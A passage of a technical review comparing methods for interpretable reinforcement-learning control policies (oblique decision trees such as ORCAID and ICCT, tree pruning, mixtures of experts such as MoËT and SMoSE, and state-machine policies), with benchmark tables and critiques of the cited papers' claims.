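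The rail policy shows why the merging step is needed. With positions spread evenly from −1 to 1, cutting at −0.5, where one mode ends, gives a score of 0.025. Cutting at 0, in the middle of a mode, gives a lower, and so better, score of 0.021. A method that always takes the best single cut therefore cuts first at 0, then at −0.5 and 0.5. This produces four leaves with the controllers 1, −2x, −2x and −1. Merging the two middle leaves recovers the three modes.

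The whole procedure runs inside a DAgger loop. ORCAID runs its own rules, finds the states where their action differs greatly from the original policy's, and adds samples only from around those states. The loop ends when no large disagreements remain or when a new round lowers the return.

Merging leaves can remove conditions from a tree. For example, two leaves with the conditions "c₀ and c₁" and "c₀ and not c₁" merge into one region with the condition c₀. For Mountain Car, merging reduces a tree of depth 3 to two rules with the controllers 0.8x + 0.4 and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure size by counting the non-zero coefficients in the conditions, the uses of conditions in the rules, and the coefficients in the controllers. The Mountain Car rules have a size of 16, with five coefficients in the three remaining conditions, six uses of those conditions, and five coefficients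 in the controllers.

### Return, error and size in the ORCAID experiments

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained three neural policies from different random seeds and fitted three surrogates to each, so every figure is an average over nine models. They measured each model's return over 1,000 episodes.

The experiments compared ORCAID with three alternatives, each with its own DAgger loop. Plain decision trees have single-variable splits and a constant output at each leaf, so they are close to VIPER without the critic. Cubist produces rules with single-variable conditions and linear controllers. RuleFit uses one linear formula for the whole state space, with extra terms that switch on when certain conditions hold. The table gives each model's return as a percentage of the neural policy's, with the model size in brackets.

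| Task | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) | 82% (61) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) | 60% (43) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) | 79% (137) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) | 78% (61) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) | 7% (94) |
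| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) | 42% (212) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) | 87% (109) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) | 85% (287) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) | 46% (721) |

For the half-cheetah, another table in the paper gives 84% for an ORCAID model of the same depth and size, so the gap to Cubist may be smaller than it looks here.

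Plain trees did about as well as ORCAID, or slightly better, on Mountain Car, Pendulum, Inverted Pendulum and Swimmer, but they were much larger. On the other five tasks they did far worse. The size measure somewhat exaggerates the difference in size, because it counts every state variable at every leaf of a plain tree, even though a constant leaf contains none. But the plain tree for Inverted Pendulum must still have about 70 leaves or more, while the depth-2 ORCAID tree has at most four.

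Cubist is the closer competitor to ORCAID. It had lower action error on test data on seven of the nine tasks and higher return on four, with a clear difference on Swimmer. ORCAID's advantage is that its models in the table are smaller on every task.

This advantage depends partly on which models the table includes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let each method's model grow until its test error stopped improving, but a lower error does not always bring a higher return. On the Inverted Pendulum, Cubist with a single rule, which is one linear controller for the whole task, had a return of 101% and a size of 4, better than every model in that row on both measures. On Swimmer, Cubist reached 95% with ten rules and a size of about 200, while ORCAID needed a size of 460 for the same return. ORCAID's advantage is clearer on Lunar Lander, Reacher and the Inverted Double Pendulum, where Cubist either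 needed a model several times larger to match ORCAID's return or never matched it.

Average error was also a poor guide to return on the Inverted Double Pendulum, two poles hinged end to end on a cart. ORCAID and Cubist had the same average error, but ORCAID matched the neural policy's return while Cubist reached only 69% of it. The system is so unstable that a small error in certain states is enough to make the poles fall.

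Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on Pendulum and Swimmer, and the choice of training states mattered most. At the depths in the table, using only five clusters lowered the return from 92% to 68% on Pendulum and from 90% to 70% on Swimmer. Replacing the linear leaves with constants lowered it less, to 78% and 83%. Removing the DAgger loop made no difference on Pendulum but lowered the return on Swimmer to 72%. Removing the merging step hardly changed the returns but made the models 17% larger on Pendulum and 26% larger on Swimmer. None of these tests kept the linear leaves while restricting each split to one variable, so the comparison with Cubist is the best available evidence on what oblique splits contribute.

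The models for the simpler tasks are small enough to read. A half-cheetah model with more than 3,000 coefficients and conditions is too large to read, and it still loses some of the return. These results don't show whether the half-cheetah policy has no short description of this kind or the method failed to find one.

### Trees trained directly by reinforcement learning

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a surrogate tree extracted from a learned policy will perform badly if trees approximate that policy badly, even if a different tree would do the task well. The alternative is to train the tree itself as the policy, so that the policy is interpretable by design.

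The obstacle is that reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by following gradients: it computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the return. A hard test gives no useful gradient, because a slight shift in the threshold leaves the action unchanged in almost every state. The usual solution is a soft split, which sends a state left with weight

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

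and right with weight 1 − p, where α sets how sharp the split is. Every parameter then has some effect on the action, but the tree is a blend of all its leaves and no longer has readable conditions.

Earlier methods trained the soft tree first and made its splits hard afterwards. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues show that this can sharply reduce performance. On an inverted pendulum task with a maximum score of 1,000, a soft tree with two constant leaves scored 1,000, and the hardened version scored 5. With linear leaves, the score fell from 1,000 to 84.

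The Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT) uses hard splits throughout training. Whenever the tree chooses an action, each node keeps only the variable with the largest weight and makes a yes-or-no decision on it. The gradient computation then treats these choices as soft, a shortcut called the straight-through trick. This makes the gradients approximate, but the tree that earns the reward during training is the same hard tree that people later read. Each leaf selects its variables in a similar way, up to a limit the designer sets in advance. During training, the tree also adds random noise to its actions so that it explores.

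Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on the inverted pendulum, a lunar lander and four driving simulations, with five random seeds for each. They tried five versions with linear leaves, which differ in how many variables each leaf can use. On every task, the best of the five scored within 2% of the best neural network or beat it. On the lunar lander, a tree with eight leaves and 165 parameters scored 300.5, compared with 298.5 for a network with 68,610 parameters. On the pendulum, a tree with two leaves and 13 parameters achieved a perfect score.

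The paper's headline improvement of up to 33% over neural networks comes from a multi-lane driving task, where the best tree scored 1,281. The 33% is relative to the average score of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and scored 646. The best of the three scored 1,240, and the tree improved on it by about 3%.

Linear leaves helped most on the lunar lander. Trees with constant leaves scored 192 there, while trees with linear leaves scored 190 with one variable per leaf, 258 with two, 276 with three and 300.5 with all of them. Allowing more variables did not always help, since in a driving task on a figure-of-eight track, trees scored 1,089 with two variables per leaf and 994 with all of them.

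Training a tree directly did not always beat training it to copy a network. On the figure-of-eight track, a plain tree with 16 constant leaves, trained with DAgger to copy a network, scored 1,114, the highest of any model. On the inverted pendulum, however, copying scored 777, while a directly trained tree with constant leaves scored 984.

The designer of an ICCT fixes the number of leaves before training, and the method does not merge them, so a driving policy with sixteen leaves may have fewer than sixteen distinct modes.

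### Pruning an extracted tree

Another way to get a small tree is to grow a large one and then prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 constant leaves to neural policies for ten tasks. On most tasks, the trees did about as well as the networks. On the half-cheetah and a two-legged walking robot, they reached 56% and 46% of the networks' returns.

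Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning. The first limits the depth of the tree. The second turns a node into a leaf when nearly all its training samples have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts the visits to each node, and removes the least-visited nodes in batches, measuring the return again after each batch. If the return has fallen too far, it undoes the removal, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. After every pruning step, all three methods merge sibling leaves that have the same action.

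The third method did best on most tasks. On the cart-pole, it reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. On a lunar lander with continuous actions, the results were less regular:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 120 | 154.6 | 58.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

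The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can improve a tree by removing branches that fit noise in the training data. But each tree's returns had a spread of about 90 to 160 points around their average across episodes, so some of the differences between trees may be due to chance.

The return is a sensible criterion for someone who wants to use the pruned tree as a controller. It is less suitable for explaining the original policy, because the procedure doesn't check that the smaller tree still takes the same actions. Visit counts are also a risky guide, since a branch that handles a rare emergency is rarely visited. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some little-used nodes are crucial, so they measure the return after each removal, but this protects such a branch only if the emergency occurs in the test runs.

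## Mixtures of experts with readable gates

A decision tree selects a controller by asking one question after another. A mixture of experts instead gives every controller a score in every state and compares the scores. Its action is the weighted average familiar from soft switching,

π(s) = g₁(s)π₁(s) + … + g_K(s)π_K(s),

where π₁, …, π_K are the simple controllers, known as experts, and g_k(s) is the weight of expert k. The function that computes the weights is the gate, or router. Most readable gates compute a linear score z_k = v_k·s + c_k for each expert and turn the scores into weights with the softmax function:

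g_k(s) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

In hard switching, the expert with the highest score acts alone.

The rail policy a = clip(−2x, −1, 1) can be written in this form. The experts are 1, −2x and −1, with scores −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1. The first score is highest when x < −0.5, the third when x > 0.5, and the second in between, so with hard switching the mixture equals the policy. Soft switching rounds the policy's corners, so at x = −0.5 the action is 0.87 instead of 1. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change which expert scores highest at any x, and it brings the soft mixture to within 0.03 of the policy.

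The weights depend only on the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Cheng and colleagues therefore read the coefficients of a gate in REALM as contrasts between regimes. Two experts have equal scores along a flat surface, so a hard linear gate with two experts is equivalent to a tree with one oblique split. With K experts, a reader may have to check K − 1 inequalities to know whether a given expert acts.

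### Fitting by expectation-maximization

Fitting a mixture is difficult because the recorded pairs of state and action don't show which expert produced each action. If they did, one could fit each expert to its own pairs and train the gate to predict the expert from the state. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between guessing which expert produced each action and fitting the experts and gate to those guesses. It needs each expert k to give a probability P_k(a | s) for every action a in state s. For continuous actions, this is usually a bell curve centred on the expert's own action.

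1. Start with a random gate and random experts.
2. Share out each pair (s, a) among the experts. Expert k gets the share h_k = g_k(s)P_k(a | s), divided by the sum of the same product over all experts.
3. Refit each expert, counting every pair in proportion to the expert's share of it.
4. Refit the gate so that its weights g_k(s) predict the shares.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

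In the rail example, suppose the pair is x = −0.4, a = 0.8, with equal gate weights and bell curves of standard deviation 0.1. The expert −2x matches the action exactly and gets 88% of the pair, the expert that always outputs 1 is off by 0.2 and gets 12%, and the expert −1 gets almost nothing. These shares depend on the recorded action, which is unavailable when the policy runs, so in step 4 the gate must learn to predict them from the state alone.

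Steps 3 and 4 do not interfere with each other, because the quantity that EM increases is a sum of two parts,

Σ h_k log g_k(s) + Σ h_k log P_k(a | s),

with both sums running over all pairs and all experts. The first part contains only the gate's parameters and the second only the experts'. The experts can therefore be any kind of model that can learn from weighted data. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, use this freedom to combine different kinds of expert in one mixture, and they prove that their gate updates never make the fit worse. EM can still settle on a poor solution if it starts badly.

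The training objective affects whether each expert is meaningful on its own. Suppose the recorded action is 0 and two experts with equal weights output 1 and −1. The error of their average is zero, although each expert is wrong by 1. EM compares each expert with the recorded action separately, so it would penalize both. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of comparison to encourage experts to specialize, in a model for tabular and time-series data.

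Hard switching uses only the expert with the highest score, so each action comes from a single formula. The softmax is unnecessary because the highest score always has the highest weight. Training is harder because a hard choice of expert, like a hard test in a tree, gives no useful gradient. As with trees, one can either train a soft mixture and harden it afterwards, or use the hard choice throughout training with an approximate gradient.

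### MoËT: trees as experts

MoËT (Mixture of Expert Trees) is a surrogate that takes the first route. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, motivate it with a small grid world where the agent can leave through a left or right door. The best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. A VIPER tree, which tests one coordinate at a time, needs 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid. MoËT needs two experts and one boundary at every size. On the 5-by-5 grid, the boundary is 1.06x + 1.11y = 4, and the experts are trees of depth 0, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

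The experts of earlier mixtures had to be differentiable, and trees are not. CART picks the test that leaves each side as uniform as possible, as measured by the Gini index 1 − Σ p_l², where p_l is the fraction of states whose correct action is l. The index is 0 when all the states call for the same action. Vasic and colleagues keep this procedure but replace the counts with the shares from step 2 of EM:

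p_l = (sum of h over the states with action l) / (sum of h over all the states).

Suppose a node holds two states where the teacher goes left and two where it goes right. Without weights, the index is 0.5, so another test could help a lot. For an expert with a share of 0.9 in each go-left state and 0.1 in each go-right state, the index is 0.18. Splitting further would improve that expert's tree little, and another expert can cover the go-right states. The leaves use the same weighted fractions as their action probabilities, which step 2 uses in the next round. After refitting the trees, the algorithm moves the gate by one gradient step instead of refitting it fully.

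Vasic and colleagues use this procedure in the VIPER loop in place of the single tree. They evaluate both the soft mixture and a hard version, MoËTh, that uses only the most probable expert. They argue that hardening has little effect on performance because training tends to push the gate's weights towards 0 or 1. This depends on the trained gate and need not hold for other models. When Paleja and colleagues hardened soft trees on the inverted pendulum, the scores collapsed.

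Vasic and colleagues compared their models with VIPER on five tasks with discrete actions. To make the comparison fair, they first increased the depth of the VIPER trees until performance stopped improving, at depth 8 on the cart-pole and depth 30 on Pong. They then compared the best models of each kind by return and by fidelity, the share of steps on which the copy takes the teacher's action.

- On the cart-pole and Pong, all the methods reached the maximum return, and MoËT had higher fidelity. On the cart-pole, it exceeded 99%, compared with 97% for VIPER.
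- On Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up, both versions of MoËT did better than VIPER on both measures.
- On Mountain Car, MoËT had the best return and the best fidelity, but some VIPER trees offered a combination of the two that no MoËT model beat.
- On the lunar lander, the best MoËTh model scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215.

On the lunar lander, the neural teacher scored 191, so a copy that scored 260 must be doing something the teacher does not. Part of the lead may also be luck, because these are the best of many trained models. Vasic and colleagues reran the selected models to check, and MoËT stayed ahead in most cases.

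MoËTh's cart-pole policy is very short. It pushes right if

2.18 · (cart position) + 7.22 · (cart velocity) + 20.64 · (pole angle) + 25.33 · (pole's angular velocity) > −1,

and otherwise pushes left. As in the grid world, both experts are constants. The VIPER tree with the best results had depth 6.

Vasic and colleagues say that interpretability is not their focus, but suggest that a person can follow a model with few variables and trees of depth 10 or less. This limit is generous, since a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. Some of the settings they tried for Pong exceeded it, with up to 32 experts and trees of depth up to 29.

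### Experts tied to states the robot has visited

A linear gate can be hard to picture, even when its weights are few. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters define each expert by an example instead. An expert consists of a prototype, which is a state s_k that the robot has actually visited, and a constant action a_k. Its influence falls with the distance between the current state and the prototype:

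w_k(s) = c_k · exp(−τ|s − s_k|²)

π(s) = (w₁a₁ + … + w_Ka_K) / (1 + w₁ + … + w_K).

The designer sets τ in advance, while training sets c_k, the strength of expert k. The 1 in the denominator is for a default action of zero. If the robot is exactly at the prototype of an expert with strength 9 and far from all the others, that expert has 90% of the weight and the default has 10%. Far from every prototype, the default has nearly all the weight. Without the default, the policy would depend on ratios of tiny numbers there and react strongly to small changes in the state. An observer can also see from a high default weight that the situation is unfamiliar.

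Expanding the square in this gate gives log w_k = log c_k − τ|s|² + 2τ s_k·s − τ|s_k|². The term −τ|s|² is the same for every prototype, so two experts have equal weight along a flat surface, as they do with linear scores. The advantage over a linear gate is that the coefficients come from a robot posture that a person can look at.

The policy is interpretable by design because reinforcement learning trains it directly. Choosing prototypes from a list of visited states is a discrete problem without gradients, so the algorithm alternates between two kinds of rounds. In the first, it adjusts the actions and strengths by gradient. In the second, it tries random swaps between current prototypes and recently visited states, then tries deleting experts. The algorithm accepts a change only if the whole policy stays close to the previous one. In a good set of prototypes, a typical state lies near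 exactly one of them. The algorithm measures this as the state's closeness to the nearest prototype minus its average closeness to the nearest three.

Akrour and colleagues also trained the same kind of policy without restricting its prototypes to real states. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and let gradients move the prototypes freely. At first no run learned to walk. After they added a constraint that kept the policy exploring for longer, on each walking task at least one of the two algorithms earned a higher return than the restricted method. But some prototypes were now impossible postures in which the robot's parts passed through each other, and the actions attached to them had no visible relation to the gait. Akrour and colleagues judged this from videos and did not test it with readers, but the impossible postures show that the prototypes had left the set of real states.

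With real prototypes, the gaits break down into recognizable movements. To see what an expert does, Akrour and colleagues place the simulated robot in the prototype's posture and apply the expert's action for five time steps. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, three experts account for the movement. One pushes off in a short burst, the next turns the ankle to bring the foot parallel to the ground, and the last handles the landing and is active longest, since the hopper spends most of its time in the air. The half-cheetah uses four experts, which push off with one leg and then the other, and extend the legs in the opposite order to land.

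These policies had ten experts each, and Akrour and colleagues selected the important ones by hand. When they trained policies with only three or four experts from the start, the robots could at best stand still. Training therefore required more experts than describing the finished gait did.

Performance also depends on the number of experts. With the largest number tried on each of seven tasks (20 or 40), the method beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With fewer experts, which are easier to inspect, the PPO and TRPO neural policies both outperformed it on every task. A two-legged walker never learned to walk, even with 40 experts, but a four-legged robot with 28 state variables learned with 10.

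### SMoSE: eight linear experts and a linear router

An expert that always outputs the same action is severely limited. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) uses linear experts and a linear router, and only the expert with the highest score acts. It trains the experts and router together with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The critic is still a neural network, but it isn't used after training.

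The model for the two-legged walker has 1,872 parameters. This total matches eight experts and a router, all with constant terms, plus a second set of weights for the random noise that the experts add during training. Without the noise weights, the finished policy has 1,008 parameters to read.

Vincze and colleagues trained ten policies per task and ran each for 100 episodes. The table compares their average return with that of neural policies and of the best other readable method. The equal-size network has about as many parameters as SMoSE, and the large one has around 70,000.

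| Task | SMoSE | Equal-size network (SAC) | Large network (SAC) | PPO network | Best rival readable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 | 3,362 | about 1,100 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 | 2,312 | about 2,000 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 | 2,327 | about 2,200 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 | 2,308 | about 6,400 |
| Reacher | −5.49 | −4.02 | −3.75 | −6.57 | about −58 |
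| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 | 93 | about 280 |

SMoSE comes close to the large network on Walker2d and beats it on Hopper, but reaches only 62% of its return on HalfCheetah. Comparing SMoSE with the equal-size network is a fairer test of how much readability reduces return, and SMoSE beats that network only on Walker2d.

The last column is much less reliable than the others, because Vincze and colleagues read the competing methods' scores off published plots. For Hopper and Ant, the competing method is the prototype method with 40 experts. Akrour and colleagues tested it in a different simulator, PyBullet, where they say the robots are heavier and the tasks generally harder. SMoSE's table also lists identical scores and spreads for that method on Ant and HalfCheetah, so at least one entry is probably a copying error.

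Adding experts helps on some tasks. On Hopper, the return rises from 2,358 with three experts to 3,329 with 32. On HalfCheetah, it rises from 6,350 to 7,925 with 16 experts. Using 32 adds only 45 points, so more linear experts would probably not close the gap to the large network. On Walker2d, three experts achieve 93% of the return of eight, so someone who wants an explanation might well prefer three.

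### Expert collapse and load balancing

Mixtures trained in this way tend to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that happens to do well early gets more of the data, improves faster, and then gets still more of the data, while the others hardly learn. The usual remedy is a penalty on unequal use. SMoSE's importance penalty is

½ · (standard deviation of the experts' importance / mean importance)²,

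where an expert's importance should be its total softmax weight over a batch of states. The penalty is zero when all eight experts are equally important and 3.5 when one expert has all the weight. A second penalty treats the experts' load in the same way. The load estimates how often each expert would come out on top if one redrew the random noise in the router's scores.

The formulas as printed do not compute these quantities. Both use π_m(s), the action of expert m, where they should use the router's score for that expert. A softmax over an expert's torques does not measure how often the expert acts. This is probably a notation error, because the surrounding text describes adding noise to the router's scores, but the paper alone does not show what the program computed.

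Equal use is also a questionable goal for an explanation. The hopper's landing expert is active far longer than the one that pushes off, and an emergency manoeuvre should be rare. A penalty that pushes all experts towards the same share can split one long mode into several or merge rare modes with common ones. Ismail and colleagues use a milder penalty that discourages leaving experts unused without requiring equal use. For an expert with average weight U, the penalty is e^(−kU) minus a constant. With k = 10, the exponential term is 1 for an unused expert, 0.37 for an expert with a tenth of the weight, and 0.05 for one with three tenths.

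### Decision trees distilled from the router

To make the router easier to read, Vincze and colleagues fit one decision tree of depth 3 per expert to predict whether that expert should act. They label the states from training with the trained router's choices and fit the trees with CART. They print all eight trees for Reacher but don't report how often the trees agree with the router.

The trees will probably disagree with the router a fair amount. The router's boundaries are oblique, and a tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, defined by single-variable splits. For the diagonal boundary across a square in the section on trees, eight such leaves misclassify at least 6% of the area. The fitting also gives the yes and no states equal total weight. If an expert acts in one state out of eight, missing one of its states counts seven times as much as wrongly assigning it another expert's state,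 so the trees will tend to assign experts too many states. Because the trees are separate, several or none can output yes in the same state. They therefore do not together form a switching rule, and only the router gives the exact condition.

### Reading one expert alone

SMoSE's policy for Reacher is a good test of how much an expert explains. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves in a plane and has to bring its fingertip to a target. Expert 4's torques are roughly −3.9 times the target's first coordinate at the first joint and 2.9Δy at the second, where Δy is the fingertip's second coordinate minus the target's. Vincze and colleagues conclude that this expert tends to move away from the target. They say the same about one of Expert 8's two torques and about most terms of Expert 3, which they think builds momentum for other experts to use.

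The signs of Expert 4's coefficients are not enough to tell what it is for, however, because a torque turns a joint, and the direction in which that moves the fingertip depends on the posture of the arm. Suppose the y-axis points up the page and the fingertip is below the target. Expert 4's second torque is then negative and turns the forearm clockwise. This moves the fingertip down, away from the target, if the forearm points right, but up, towards the target, if it points left. Torque also changes speed before it changes position, so a torque that pushes the fingertip away from the target may be slowing an arm that is already approaching it.

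The written account also contains errors. For Expert 1, the formula sets the first torque equal to the target's first coordinate, but the text describes a strong push in the opposite direction.

The condition under which an expert acts is just as hard to read in isolation. Vincze and colleagues describe when each expert's score is large, but an expert acts only when its score is larger than the other seven. Four of the printed scores are:

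- S₁ = 2.7y − 5.6Δy
- S₂ = −3.5y + 8.3Δy
- S₇ = −2.5y + 6.4Δy
- S₈ = −2.6y + 10.3Δy

Going by the printed formulas, Expert 7 never acts, although according to the text it acts when the target's y-coordinate is negative and the fingertip is far above the target. Up to rounding, S₇ equals 0.149·S₁ + 0.766·S₂ + 0.085·S₈. These weights add up to 1, so S₇ is a weighted average of the other three scores and can't exceed the largest of them.

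The real router may still select it, because the printed formulas keep only the larger weights. Omitting the small weights is itself a weakness, since a small weight on a quantity that varies widely, such as an angular velocity, can matter more than a large weight on a short distance.

An expert's full formula gives the exact torque the policy applies in a given state, and how that torque would change if the fingertip were slightly further to the left. It does not explain why the torque helps, which depends on the arm's posture and on which experts act next. Turning the hopper's ankle would also look pointless on its own. Akrour and colleagues plot the experts' activity over time, which shows that the ankle turns between push-off and landing, so the movement makes sense as preparation for landing. Vincze and colleagues describe each expert in the Reacher policy without such a timeline.

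### When the gate makes the decision

Some researchers object to the whole approach. Cheng and colleagues argue that when the gate and experts learn together, the gate can absorb much of the logic, making it hard to tell whether an output comes from the gate, the experts or their interaction. An explanation that shows only the simple experts would then leave out much of the logic behind the output.

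In the extreme case, the experts are constants and everything that depends on the state happens in the gate, as when the controllers 1 and −1 blended into −tanh(2x) on the rail. The same two experts can reproduce any policy π whose actions lie between −1 and 1, with the gate

g₁(s) = (1 + π(s))/2 and g₂(s) = (1 − π(s))/2.

The weighted average is then g₁(s) − g₂(s) = π(s). Both experts are as simple as possible and the fidelity is perfect, but the gate is the original neural network in another form, so the mixture does not explain how the network works.

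With hard switching, two constant experts can produce only two different actions, so this construction fails unless the policy itself has just two actions, as on the cart-pole.

A simple gate is a better safeguard. MoËTh's cart-pole policy is a real example of the extreme case, with two constant experts and a gate that makes every decision, yet it is fully readable because the gate is a single inequality. The prototype policies also have constant experts. It matters little which part makes the decision if a person can read that part. By this standard, SMoSE's linear router is acceptable in principle, although comparing eight scores over many variables is laborious. Ismail and colleagues offer their model with either a readable gate or a neural one. With the neural gate, a person can still read the formula behind each prediction but can't see why that formula was used.

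Another approach is to fix the gate before training the experts, so that it cannot adapt to them. REALM does this for tabular and image data by deriving its regimes from a network's activation patterns. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) uses the opposite order in a system that steers many agents across a map. It trains several specialized policies, freezes them, and only then trains the router. Each expert therefore works as a policy on its own, but the switching condition is unreadable because the router is a neural network that blends the experts' scores for five possible actions.

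Separate training can worsen control. D'Souza and colleagues list joint training of the router and experts as an advantage of their mixture, and their separately trained racing controllers crashed on mixed tracks. Ismail and colleagues train everything together until it converges, then freeze the experts and retrain only the gate. This improves the gate's choices, but the experts were still trained with the earlier gate.

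To measure how much a trained policy with linear experts relies on its gate, one can replace each expert with its average action, leave the gate unchanged, and run the policy again. If the return hardly falls, the policy's performance depends almost entirely on the gate.

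## Switching rules with memory

A tree or a gate picks the controller from the current state alone. This works badly when a manoeuvre has to continue after the situation that started it has passed. For example, a car boxed in between two parked cars drives forward until it nearly touches the one in front, reverses until it nearly touches the one behind, and repeats this until it can swing out. Suppose its rule is to reverse when the gap in front is 0.31 metres or less and to drive forward otherwise. Once the car has backed up a centimetre, the gap is above 0.31 metres and the rule sends it forward again, so it jitters on the spot. With half a metre free at each end, the right action depends on whether the car was going forward or backing up.

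### State-machine policies

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses this car as its main example. Its state-machine policy has a finite set of modes, including a start mode and an end mode. Each mode m has a simple controller H_m, and each ordered pair of modes has a switching condition, which returns a number and holds when that number is at least zero. In mode m with observation o, the policy takes the action H_m(o). It then moves to mode m′ if the condition for going from m to m′ holds. If several conditions hold, it makes the switch with the largest number, and if none hold, it stays in m.

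The policy that they learned for the car goes straight from the start mode to mode 1 and has three working modes:

| Mode | Speed | Steering angle | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | mode 2 when the front gap ≤ 0.31; mode 3 when x ≤ −1.13 |
| 2: backward and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | mode 1 when the rear gap ≤ 0.33 |
| 3: forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | end when the heading ≤ 1.58 |

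Here x is the car's sideways position, and a heading of about 1.57 (a quarter turn, in radians) is parallel to the lane. In the standard model of a slow car, the turning rate is proportional to the speed times the tangent of the steering angle. That product is positive in modes 1 and 2, so the nose swings further left whether the car is going forward or backward. In mode 3 it is negative, and the car straightens.

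The policy can go round the loop between modes 1 and 2 twice in a large space and ten times in a tight one, using the same rules and without counting its passes.

### How the teacher and student build the machine

Inala and colleagues first tried to optimize all the numbers in the machine directly, but the search got stuck in poor solutions even on the training tasks. Their method instead alternates between a teacher and a student. The teacher is an optimizer with a model of the car's motion, not a neural policy that needs explaining, so the finished machine is interpretable by design.

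1. For each of several starting positions, the teacher computes a plan without loops or conditions. A plan is a list of simple controllers with a duration for each, such as "forward and left for 0.9 seconds, then backward and right for 0.7 seconds".
2. The student gives each segment of each plan a probability of belonging to each mode, using expectation-maximization.
3. It sets each mode's controller to the weighted average of the segments in that mode.
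4. For each ordered pair of modes, it searches for a condition that first becomes true at the moment when the plans change from one to the other.
5. The teacher plans again, now preferring plans that the student's machine would be likely to produce, and the process returns to step 2.

In step 4, a condition compares one variable with a threshold, or joins several such comparisons with "and" and "or". The search starts from "always switch" and adds one comparison at a time, keeping whichever fits the timing best. Using several starting positions helps rule out coincidences. In a single plan, the car might start reversing when the front gap reaches 0.31 and also when its position along the street reaches 7.2, so both conditions fit. If the front car is somewhere else in the next plan, only the gap condition still fits.

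The preference in step 5 is there because a parking problem has many solutions. From one starting position the optimizer might choose two long sweeps, and from another five short ones with different steering, and no small machine does both. The teacher therefore maximizes

λR(τ) + log p(τ | π),

where R(τ) is the reward of plan τ, p(τ | π) is the probability that the student's current machine π would produce it, and λ sets the balance. The probability is too hard to compute exactly, so the teacher samples plans from the student, keeps the ten best, and pulls its own plan towards them. In an illustration with two starting positions, the student's rewards were −0.30 and −0.36 after one round and −0.15 and −0.04 after two, where 0 is perfect.

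The machines in these experiments had two to four modes. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, a 2021 paper on policies written as short programs, objects that the complexity of such machines can grow quadratically with the number of modes. Each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of modes may need its own switching condition, so four modes may need 12 conditions and ten may need 90. Inala and colleagues accept this limit and recommend state machines only for tasks that need a few modes.

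### Do state machines generalize better than neural policies?

Inala and colleagues claim that their policies carry over to longer versions of a task. They trained the car with 12 to 13.5 metres between the parked cars and tested it with 11 to 12. For the other tests, they doubled the length of a quadcopter's obstacle course and ran the cart-pole for 300 seconds instead of 5, with a pole twice as long. On four of the six main tasks, the state machine succeeded in every test run. On the two quadcopter courses it had some collisions, all near the end. Neural policies mostly did well in training but failed the tests, except on the pendulum and the swimmer. For each method, they trained five policies and reported the one that did best in training, so these results come from good runs rather than typical ones.

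In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited this experiment and three other papers with similar claims. For the parking task, they trained 30 state machines and 15 DQN neural policies, and ran each from 100 starting positions in training conditions and 100 in test conditions.

| Policy | Success in training | Success in tests | Policies that passed all 100 tests |
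|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 |
| DQN | 86% | 18% | 0 of 15 |

Performance drops much less from training to test for the state machines, but a policy that usually fails in training has little room to drop. The two perfect machines are better evidence for the original claim, since they show that a correct machine works in tighter spaces than it trained on. However, the learning method rarely finds one. If each run has a 2 in 30 chance of finding a perfect machine, five runs will include one only 29% of the time, so picking the best of five explains part of the earlier success but probably not all of it.

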